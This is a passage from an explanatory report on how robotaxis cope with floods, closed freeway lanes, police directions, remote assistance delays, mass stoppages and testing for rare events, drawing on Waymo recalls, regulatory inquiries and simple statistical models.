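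NHTSA has yet to establish why. A car may rank its rules correctly but still break one because it has wrong information about the bus. In a January 2026 case that the NTSB is investigating, the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus was not signalling.

An exception for floods could go wrong in the same way. If a car may reverse against traffic whenever its software predicts rising water, a later update that changes the predictions could make cars reverse down wet but safe streets. The exception should therefore require more than one kind of evidence, such as a waterline that has risen over several minutes and a passenger who confirms the rise.

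### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recall of June 2026 is closer to the flood case, because the cars drove into areas closed to traffic. Six Waymos passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the defect to failing to recognise the work zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

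Waymo did not name the other hazards. A car might, for instance, have rated slowing sharply in fast traffic as more dangerous than passing a row of cones. If so, it broke one rule to avoid something worse, as a car escaping a flood may need to do. But it was wrong about which was worse, and its mistake put road workers at risk.

The new software improved recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Slowing down is probably the most useful of these changes for floods, because it works even when the car can't identify the hazard with certainty. All the cars had the software by 29 June.

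It did not work for long. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came days after another software update meant to keep the cars away from such lanes. Nobody was hurt, but the California DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways until Waymo shows that its corrections work (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban took effect on 11 November, but the department announced it only on the 17th (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for which it is still working on a remedy.

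In one of the incidents behind the ban, on 6 November, a Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break without cones. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back from something ahead. He was confused the first time he met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, even though no sign or road marking would have told him to.

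Waymo issued another recall in November for junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car should presumably remember a person's directions even when it can no longer see them.

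An officer's directions normally override signs, signals and road markings, so they belong high on any ranked list. If an officer waves the robotaxi out of the dip through a red light, it should go. But if the officer waves it into floodwater that a fire engine might get through but a robotaxi might not, the rule about injuries should still come first. Hogan also asks what a car should do when the person waving is not a police officer. In a flood, that person may well be a neighbour trying to help, so ideally the car would not ignore them.

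### People caught in the water outside the car

Suppose the robotaxi reaches dry ground, and its cameras then show a driver standing on the roof of the stalled car. Traffic law prohibits the ADS from hitting the driver, but it is debatable whether the ADS has any further duty to that person.

The least demanding position is that a driverless car has no duty to rescue a stranger. In England and most American states, the law does not generally require bystanders to rescue strangers. The exceptions include people who caused the danger and transport companies, which have to look after their own passengers. A robotaxi operator therefore probably has a much greater duty to its passenger than to a stranger stranded on a roof. This position is easy to implement in software, and it makes some practical sense because a car that has trouble recognising a flood is unlikely to be good at rescuing people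 from one.

Yet it sets the standard too low, because reporting the person would take so little effort. The car already has its location, video of the scene and a connection to its operator. Minnesota, one of the few states that require bystanders to give reasonable help, lets them meet that duty by calling for help. The obvious objection is that dispatchers would soon ignore the reports if too many were false alarms. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles reported one imaginary emergency a week, that would make about 640 a day, or more than 40 in each of the 15 cities where Paoletto says the company operates. The operator could avoid this by having an employee look at the images before calling, which might take a minute. With that check, a duty to report seems hard to argue against.

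Drivers already have to give way to emergency vehicles, but a robotaxi failed to do so in Austin in March 2026. It was on its way to collect a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting when it stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* describes a bystander's video in which the car creeps forward as a police car pulls up behind it. An officer gets out and talks to the company through the car's speaker. After at least a minute, the car drives off into a parking garage. The ambulance service confirmed that the car had briefly held up one ambulance, but said the delay did not significantly affect patient care.

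The reason the car stayed there is not public. Its behaviour was nearly the reverse of the school bus failure, in which cars moved off because their software too readily classified them as being in the way. A single weight for "avoid impeding priority vehicles" is unlikely to suit both situations. The car needs to distinguish a bus that requires traffic to stay still from an ambulance that needs it to move.

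In a flood, giving way also affects where the car should stop. Rescuers may need the only lane shallow enough to drive through, and a robotaxi stopped there is in their way even before a siren can be heard. The planner could treat the shallowest lane like a fire station entrance and stop elsewhere if it can.

A duty to help when the burden is small goes further than permission to break a rule. German criminal law punishes people who fail to give necessary help in an emergency when they could do so without substantial danger to themselves. Vermont has a similar law, with a fine of up to $100. Both laws apply to people, but designers could reasonably use the same test for cars. An empty robotaxi at the top of the slope could keep its hazard lights on to warn the next driver, relay a dispatcher's voice to the person on the roof, or unlock its doors to give someone shelter. Opening the doors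 to strangers is a bigger imposition when a passenger is aboard, and the passenger should have a say.

An empty car trying to reach somebody in floodwater should stop at the water's edge until driverless cars can judge depth and current much better than they do now. If human life comes before property, as the German commission held, losing the car would be acceptable. But a car that starts to float could drift into the person it was meant to save, or block a boat coming to rescue them.

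British law may eventually require driverless cars to do more than avoid harm. Under the 2024 Act, the government must write safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport began gathering evidence on those principles in June 2025. Many careful and competent drivers would phone for help if they saw a person on a car roof, and nearly all would clear the road for an ambulance. But the Act sets a standard of safety, and calling for help is arguably a matter of decency rather than driving. If ministers want driverless cars to report people in danger, they should say so explicitly instead of leaving manufacturers to infer it.

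### Orders from the passenger

When Rachael Knudsen's robotaxi took the deeper lane in Atlanta, she could tell that the other lane was probably passable. In an ordinary taxi, she could have told the driver. Waymo lets passengers ask the car to pull over, but pulling over is the wrong thing to ask for in a flooded lane.

Letting passengers order the car to move has dangers. They may be drunk, panicking or malicious, and from the back seat they can't see a child behind the car. The risk also falls partly on people outside the car. But passengers can feel water around their feet, which a roof camera can't detect.

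What they know is useful as evidence even if they never get to give orders. Suppose the ADS puts the chance that it is standing in dangerous water at 1%. Suppose also that nine in ten passengers in such water would report it, and that one in a hundred passengers elsewhere would report it by mistake. By Bayes' rule, a report raises the chance to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

That is more than enough to justify sounding an alarm, urgently calling a remote assistant and checking the lane behind again, but it does not justify reversing without a view of that lane.

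How much a passenger's order should count depends on who bears the risk. A passenger who wants to get out of a stationary car is mostly risking their own safety, so the door should open, after a warning if there is a current. Reversing also puts other people at risk, so the car should obey an order to reverse only if its sensors show a clear lane. Within those limits, the passenger's preference could settle a close decision, such as whether to leave now or wait ten minutes for help. The car should refuse an order to drive forward into water of unknown depth.

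Passengers also need to be able to stop a car that is moving when it shouldn't. Wilkins describes a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi drove them at speed through a freeway construction zone in May with police in pursuit. Obeying an order to stop would have put nobody at much risk if the car had slowed gradually and pulled over, and the police wanted it to stop too.

The company should be responsible for the result even when the car acts on a passenger's order, because the company decides which orders the car will accept and what it checks first. The law is moving in that direction. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and Britain's 2024 Act makes companies, not passengers, responsible for the driving. A passenger who lies about a flood could reasonably share the blame, but a frightened passenger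 who mistakes a deep puddle for a flood should not have to worry about paying for any damage.

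## Help from a human at a distance

A remote agent could suggest a way out of the dip, talk to the passenger and call the fire service. Much of the public information about this kind of help comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven American companies 14 questions in February 2026. He published their letters in March with a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

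### One request from start to finish

At Waymo, people normally help with the driving only after the ADS requests it. When the ADS encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, which the company's software assigns to a free agent with the right certification. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and answers. The ADS accepts or rejects the answer, and the agent is then available to help another car. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path round an obstacle.

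On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB, the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

A Motional car sends a proposed plan along with its question. If traffic blocks a pickup area, for instance, the agent can approve the plan or suggest two lane changes to get round the blockage. The ADS then checks whether it can carry out the manoeuvre safely.

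Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compares the agents who help his company's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because aircraft dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents only respond to requests. In a flood, an ADS that has classified the scene as "stationary car, wet road" may never send a request, so the passenger would have to raise the alarm.

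### Signal delay and human delay

Waymo's median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad. Sending an image to an agent in the Philippines and receiving an answer therefore involves about half a second of signal delay. A car at 25 mph travels 5.6 metres in that time, compared with 3.4 metres during the shorter delay to and from an agent in the United States. But if the car is standing in water that rises 5 cm a minute, the water rises less than half a millimetre during either delay.

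The report from Markey's office treats differences in signal delay as a safety risk. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and Motional reported 300 from car to agent and 80 in the other direction. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That figure applies to a person steering a moving car, and the report acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

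For a car waiting in a flood, the total delay is

t<sub>help</sub> = t<sub>queue</sub> + t<sub>signal</sub> + t<sub>understand</sub> + t<sub>answer</sub>

and t<sub>signal</sub> is by far the smallest term. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that the average time from request to advice, including the agent's review, was "a matter of seconds". That average covers many easy questions. An agent who joins a car in a flooded dip has to work out where the water is deepest, check the lane behind and find out whether the passenger can walk. A minute would be quick, and the agent would be judging the depth from the same muddy surface that the car's cameras show.

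### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their agents intervene. Waymo also withheld information about any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part, its internal procedures, and the number of cars per agent. It said competitors could use this information. May Mobility withheld the same categories of information. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures for signal delay.

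Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles. But without the total number of interactions, these percentages don't show whether the cars need less help overall.

Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. With November's fleet of 4,488, the same 70 agents would have about 64 vehicles each. Waymo says it adjusts staffing to demand and its cars send fewer requests for help per mile than before, so the ratio may be adequate on an ordinary day.

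Markey wants to know how often agents intervene because it would show how autonomous the cars are. For emergencies, it would be more useful to know how many requests a company can answer at once and how long the slowest answers take. A fleet that rarely needs help may have few agents, which could leave it badly prepared for a day when every car needs one.

### What an agent may do

The companies' letters describe the following powers.

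| Company | What a remote agent can do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; specialists can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | No, according to Waymo |
| Tesla | Change the path or destination, nudge the car forward or back, lock or unlock doors | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |
| Motional | Approve or change the car's plan, direct it to move or stop | No |
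| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No |

The powers Tesla gives its remote agents look the most useful in the flooded dip. An agent could unlock the doors, then reverse the car 40 metres to dry ground in about nine seconds at 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a car from a "compromising position" without waiting for someone to reach it. An agent can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, other options have failed and the ADS grants access. The software also checks the connection quality, which a storm may have reduced.

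Remote driving has its own risks. With a total signal delay of half a second, a car at 10 mph moves more than two metres before the agent's reaction to a new obstacle can take effect, and someone wading behind a reversing car could be closer than that.

Waymo's 2 mph prompt is meant only to move a stopped car a short distance forward, at fixed steering angles, from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. Only the Event Response Team, a group of senior agents based in the United States, may use it. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the prompt outside training.

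Three months later, the passenger in the Atlanta flood told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that an agent had twice had to reverse her car out of water. Her account is evidence that the car backed out after she had contact with staff, but it doesn't establish who controlled the steering and pedals, which she could not have seen from the back seat. Waymo's statement predates her ride, so it doesn't directly contradict her account. The prompt Waymo described only moves a car forward.

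Most likely, an agent suggested reversing and the ADS drove the car. In its letter, Waymo mentions a 2024 video in which one of its cars backs up to make space during a remote session, so the software can do this. This explanation would also fit the company's later statement that its staff cannot drive the cars. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so its records could show what happened, but it has not published them.

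### Can the car reject bad advice?

Every company told Markey that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if an agent's pictures were out of date. The report from Markey's office cites the school bus in Austin as a reason to doubt these assurances.

An ADS can check a suggested path against its own sensor data. In another part of Waymo's video, the car delays taking a path because a cyclist is about to enter it. In Austin, however, the car requested a fact it had been unable to determine on its own, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

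It could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the ADS puts the chance that the bus is signalling at 60%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

If passing a signalling bus is 200 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait unless the chance that the bus is signalling is below about 0.5%. A second agent who independently answered "No" would lower that chance to about 0.015%, and the car could go. Asking twice would help less in a flood, because two agents looking at the same brown water may make the same mistake.

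Markey's office asked whether the agent involved in the Austin incident held an American driving licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a licence recognised there, which the report criticises. But this agent was in Michigan, so employing only domestic agents would not have prevented the error. The report also raises the question of whether the agent saw outdated pictures. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

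### Who is driving?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that remote assistants do part of the driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he gives the example of an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light. Waymo had described an assistant's advice as "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer.

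Under the engineering standard J3016 for automated driving, a Level 4 system needs no human to take over within its design limits, a Level 3 system needs a human who is ready to take over, and a Level 2 system needs constant human supervision. Koopman suggests that a Waymo may in effect drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith thinks a car is arguably at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

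The companies reply that their software controls the car throughout and decides whether to act on advice. Waymo adds that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its remote assistance programme in 2025 and found that it followed industry best practice. Aurora says its trucks remain safe if nobody answers, because they can make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Koopman is right that an agent can make the decisive judgement, as one did in Austin. The audit shows that Waymo follows the industry's definition of remote assistance, but not whether that definition is good. Classifying agents as drivers would affect their licences and who is accountable for their mistakes. But as Koopman says, the main issue is whether the car and the agent are safe together.

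### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request.

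Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the area affected by the outage. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Cars stopped in traffic to wait for answers, and some blocked other robotaxis.

Waymo at first declined to give regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later disclosed 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. That is about two per car, or one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere. The figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city still does not know where the cars stopped or for how long,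 because Waymo claims those details are confidential.

In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone collecting it. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders. The city's records show that first responders moved a car in at least four incidents. One city transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes behind a stalled Waymo.

Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over so it could bring them back to depots in batches. Even so, most complaints to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m.

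Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems fair, since the confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had introduced the rule as a precaution early in its deployment and had not adapted it to a much larger fleet.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had changed how its operations team responds to outages and improved staffing for major incidents. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company's representative could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

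The software change should reduce requests for human help in the next blackout. It would do little in a flood, because the requests would be about water instead of traffic lights.

### When many cars ask at once

On an ordinary day, cars tend to need help at different times, so a remote agent can help one car past a badly parked lorry and then help another at a broken gate. A disaster can put hundreds of cars in the same difficulty within minutes.

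If n requests arrive together, m agents are free and each request takes s minutes, the last car waits

(⌈n/m⌉ − 1) × s

minutes before an agent starts on its request, where ⌈n/m⌉ is n/m rounded up. With 300 requests, 70 agents and one minute each, the agents deal with 280 requests in four minutes. The last 20 cars therefore wait four minutes for an agent and get their answers after five. If one of them is the robotaxi in the dip, standing in 15 cm of water that is rising 5 cm a minute, the water will reach the critical depth of 40 cm just as the answer arrives.

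The real wait could be longer because Waymo reserves its most complex and urgent tasks for its Event Response Team. Only about half of Waymo's agents are in the United States, including everyone on that team. If all 300 cars needed a specialist from the team and at most 35 were available, the last car would wait at least eight minutes.

If cars keep sending 100 requests a minute and agents can answer only 70, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting and a new request takes almost 13 minutes to reach an agent. Stalled cars can make this worse by blocking others, which then ask for help too. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create even longer delays than a shortage of agents would.

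If each car attached its time budget to its request, agents could help the car with the least time left first. Moving the flooded robotaxi from the end of the queue to the front would cut its wait from four minutes to zero, and the four cars ahead of it would each wait only one minute longer. This works only if the ADS has detected the rising water, or if the passenger's call can move the car up the queue.

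A smaller fleet also shortens the queue. If Waymo took half its cars off the road before a storm and only 150 requested assistance, the last car would wait two minutes. Hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, but a company could train other staff to assist them when a storm is forecast.

Remote staff can't help a car that has lost its connection. The San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith wondered at first whether a loss of communications had caused the jams. Waymo has since blamed the backlog, but floods and earthquakes can also damage phone masts and their power supply.

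Waymo has four remote assistance centres and can move work between them if one fails. This doesn't help if the network around the car fails. Waymo says a car that loses contact can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In a flood, the car also needs a way to leave the area and warn its passenger without a connection.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the trouble began at 8:57 p.m. and that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

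A passenger named Lu was in a robotaxi that stopped in the middle of Wuhan's Third Ring Road, with large trucks speeding past on both sides. In his video, described in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, the car's emergency call system repeatedly hangs up. He eventually reached customer service on another number. Another passenger needed half an hour to get through, according to ForkLog (2026).

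A traffic officer said the doors could open but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, GDN Online reported. Police said nobody was injured, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

Police blamed a "system failure" without identifying the system, so it is unclear whether the cars had lost contact with Baidu, shared a software fault or stopped for some other reason. In San Francisco, a surge in demand outside the company caused the backlog, whereas the Wuhan failure seems to have started within the service. But in both cities, the cars were programmed to stop, and so many stopped at once that people could not reach the company. Extra agents would not have helped Lu much if his calls could not get through. An emergency button that can also dial the public emergency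 number directly would give passengers another way to get help.

### Reaching the rescuers, and being reached by them

A remote agent can help by contacting the emergency services. After a Waymo hit a pupil in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The pupil reported minor injuries. In a flood, an agent could give rescuers the car's exact position and tell them how many people are aboard, even if the passenger is too frightened to explain.

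Rescuers also need to reach the company, and during the blackout they often could not. San Francisco's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself. Dispatchers had the same problem on 8 June 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

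These delays affected emergencies unrelated to robotaxis. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m., the city told companies to keep their cars away from a building fire, but a Waymo still blocked a fire crew. At 5:53 p.m., a dispatcher who had called about the Waymo was on hold.

Firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If staff cannot move the car remotely, they can release it for a firefighter to drive. According to SFCTA, San Francisco County's transport planning agency, Waymo and city officials agree that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. In a flood, a firefighter might have to wade to the car to move it.

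California now requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Covington (2026) also describes the state's two-minute limit for directing cars out of an area. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Under the two-minute rule, Waymo would have had to send its instruction at the December fire by 5:34 p.m.

If companies obey them, the rules should prevent another 53-minute wait on hold, but the car may still be stuck after someone answers the call. The 30-second limit also covers only calls from first responders, and a passenger who calls Waymo's Rider Support from a flooding car has no such guarantee.

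## Testing a car for events nobody has listed

A company can rehearse a jammed hotline or a flooded underpass once someone has thought of it. It also has to estimate how often its cars will meet events that nobody has listed, and how the cars will behave when they do. The obvious method is to drive the cars a very long way and record what happens.

### What road miles can show

By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Suppose some kind of event never happened in all those miles. If its chance is p on every mile, the chance of driving n miles without it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record solves

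(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 271.3 million miles, the upper limit is one event per 90 million miles.

That would be very rare for a single car but not for a fleet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars covered about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace they drive 90 million miles in 23 weeks, so an event that has never happened to a Waymo could still happen about twice a year.

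The rule also assumes that the cars and the roads stay the same. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If only the latest week's miles counted, the limit would be one event per 1.3 million miles, or three in the following week. Counting only that week is too strict, since few updates change everything, but outsiders can't tell which of the older miles still count. Another engineer in the discussion defends the simple calculation as a check on optimism, because a safety claim that fails when every mile counts would also fail if some miles were excluded.

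Nearly all the miles are irrelevant to floods because the cars drove them on dry or merely wet roads. Waymo has not published the more relevant figure, which is how often a car has stood in deep water with someone inside. If there had been ten such cases, with nobody hurt, the chance of serious harm in the next one could still be as high as 26%. The lack of reported deaths in flooded robotaxis is therefore only weak evidence that passengers are safe in them.

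In 2016 the research organisation RAND concluded that test driving could not show with reasonable confidence that driverless cars were safer than human drivers, as *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recounts. Waymo's commercial fleet has since driven far enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths.

More driving is a slow way to find unlisted dangers. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes this to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the great variety of driving scenes. Ten features with five possible values each, such as the light, the slope and the depth of water, allow almost ten million combinations. On highways, developers know the typical objects and how they behave, but a car is considerably more likely to meet an unknown situation in urban traffic, according to *Challenges of engineering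 safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021).

### How many surprises are left

A company can estimate how incomplete its list is from the events it has already recorded. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during wartime codebreaking. If N is the number of events so far and N<sub>1</sub> the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N<sub>1</sub>/N

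Suppose a fleet has logged 200 unusual events. Debris on the road accounts for 80, blocked lanes for 50, dead traffic lights for 20 and loose animals for 10. The other 40 are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind not yet in the log is then about 40/200, or 20%. This is because if you took each event out of the log in turn, the rest of the log would contain no other event of its kind in 40 of the 200 cases.

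The estimate depends on how engineers sort events. If they group the 40 oddities under "other obstruction", no kind of event has occurred only once and the estimate falls to zero, although the cars are just as likely to meet something new. The estimate also relies on the cars continuing to drive in similar conditions, so it could be too low if they move to a new city. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be.

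The public flood record contains six failures: one in San Antonio, three during Rachael Knudsen's ride in Atlanta and two in San Francisco. That is far too few for a reliable estimate, but no two were alike, so the record seems to be missing other kinds of failure.

Koopman warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that fixing each problem after it occurs may never achieve acceptable safety if a large enough share of all surprises comes from the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare.

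| | Ten kinds of surprise | A million kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 1 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises per million miles at first | 10 | 10 |
| Kinds met in 271.3 million miles | All 10 | About 2,700 |
| Surprises per million miles after perfect fixes | 0 | 9.97 |

The second company has done 270 times as much repair work and is hardly any safer. Real roads presumably lie between these extremes, with some common surprises that are well worth fixing and many rare ones.

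The second column also assumes that each fix covers only one kind of event, which is too pessimistic. A rule to stop short of water of unknown depth covers burst mains, overflowing rivers and spouting manholes. If each fix covered 100 kinds, the 2,700 fixes could remove up to 27% of the surprises. But some fixes fail even in the case that prompted them, as happened with school buses. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, suspects that training a system end to end makes bad behavior harder to remove. He says the aim was always to catch enough cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, not to catch them all. He thinks even this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

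Human drivers handle unfamiliar dangers with a few general responses. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a television image from Japan in 2011 of motorists making U-turns and driving away from a tsunami. Most of them had probably never practised for one. The paper argues that engineers can design machines to handle events they did not predict. Retreating from a growing danger along a route known to be clear is a plausible response to start with. A company can test whether a car can do this without listing every danger that might require it.

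### Choosing tests instead of waiting for events

A scenario library is a collection of situations that a car must handle, usually in simulation. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a method that uses 118 selected cases in place of billions of miles of driving. The driving system passes or fails each case, and the method weights the results to estimate an accident rate on real roads.

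Each case lasts 15 seconds, so the whole set amounts to less than half an hour of driving. Fifteen seconds is long enough for most collisions but too short for a flood. Water rising 5 cm a minute gains just over a centimetre in that time, so a car that would wait in a dip until it floated could pass every case. The method also cannot select situations that nobody has described.

A closed track lets engineers test a car with real water. They can flood a dip to a known depth, send an empty car towards it and see whether it stops. But testing every combination of just five depths, four current speeds, three kinds of light and four road layouts once already takes 240 runs. Clean water on a track may also be easier to judge than brown runoff, because the bottom is visible.

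A simulator can run thousands of variations of a scenario and search for failures. The simplest search starts with two depths of water: 10 cm, where the car rightly drives on, and 60 cm, where it rightly stops. The program then tests the midpoint and keeps halving the range in which the car switches from driving on to stopping. Six runs locate the switch to within a centimetre. If it happens at 45 cm, engineers have found a dangerous fault without needing a real flood.

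To estimate how often such a fault would cause trouble, they have to correct for having made floods artificially common. Let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in scene x and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) the probability of that scene on real roads, and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The failure rate is then

average over the simulated scenes of f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a car meets a flooded dip on one real trip in a million but on every simulated trip, and it fails in 3% of the simulations. The estimated failure rate is then three per 100 million real trips. If flooded dips are actually ten times as common, the true rate is ten times as high. For an event nobody has listed, the real frequency is unknown and the simulations usually don't include it, so the estimate leaves it out.

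The other traffic in a simulator may also be too well behaved. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that current models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour badly. They found that a type of power law describes the variation in both human and automated driving. Doubling a deviation from three standard deviations to six makes it more than a million times rarer under a bell curve, but doubling a deviation makes it only eight times rarer under a plain power law with an exponent of 3. A simulator that uses a bell curve will therefore almost never produce a driver who suddenly reverses out of an underpass.

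### Does simulated water behave like real water?

Waymo (2026) announced a world model in February, two months before the San Antonio flood. This neural network generates artificial surroundings that change as the car drives through them. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a large, varied collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that the fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a fire, and a cul-de-sac under standing floodwater with furniture floating in it.

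Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and traffic, or make the car drive differently to see what would have happened. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo's cameras and lidar would record in the same place. This could let Waymo turn a bystander's video of a flooded street into a test.

Waymo said that simulating such events prepares its software for them long before it meets them on the road. That preparation had not worked in San Antonio. The generated scenes could still be useful, since the announcement includes no results for how the software drove in them, and a still pool in a cul-de-sac is a different problem from a current across a 40 mph road. But a flood scene helps only if engineers use it to check and correct the car's response.

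The simulated lidar needs particular care. Waymo says its further training transfers knowledge from two-dimensional video into lidar data, but a video of a flood contains no lidar data. Real water makes many lidar pulses disappear or seem to come from below the road. If the world model produced a solid, level surface, the software might detect simulated floods easily and miss real ones. The car's movement could also be wrong, because a network that has learned what water looks like may draw convincing ripples around the wheels while the simulated car keeps all its grip in half a metre of water.

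The Brisbane flood recordings could provide a check, because Malone and colleagues recorded most of the same roads both flooded and dry. An engineer could give the simulator a dry recording, have it add the water, and compare the result with the real flood in three ways:

- **Sensor data:** whether the same share of lidar pulses returns from the water.
- **Detection:** whether the same water detector gets a similar score on real and simulated images.
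- **Driving:** whether the software decides to stop at the same point.

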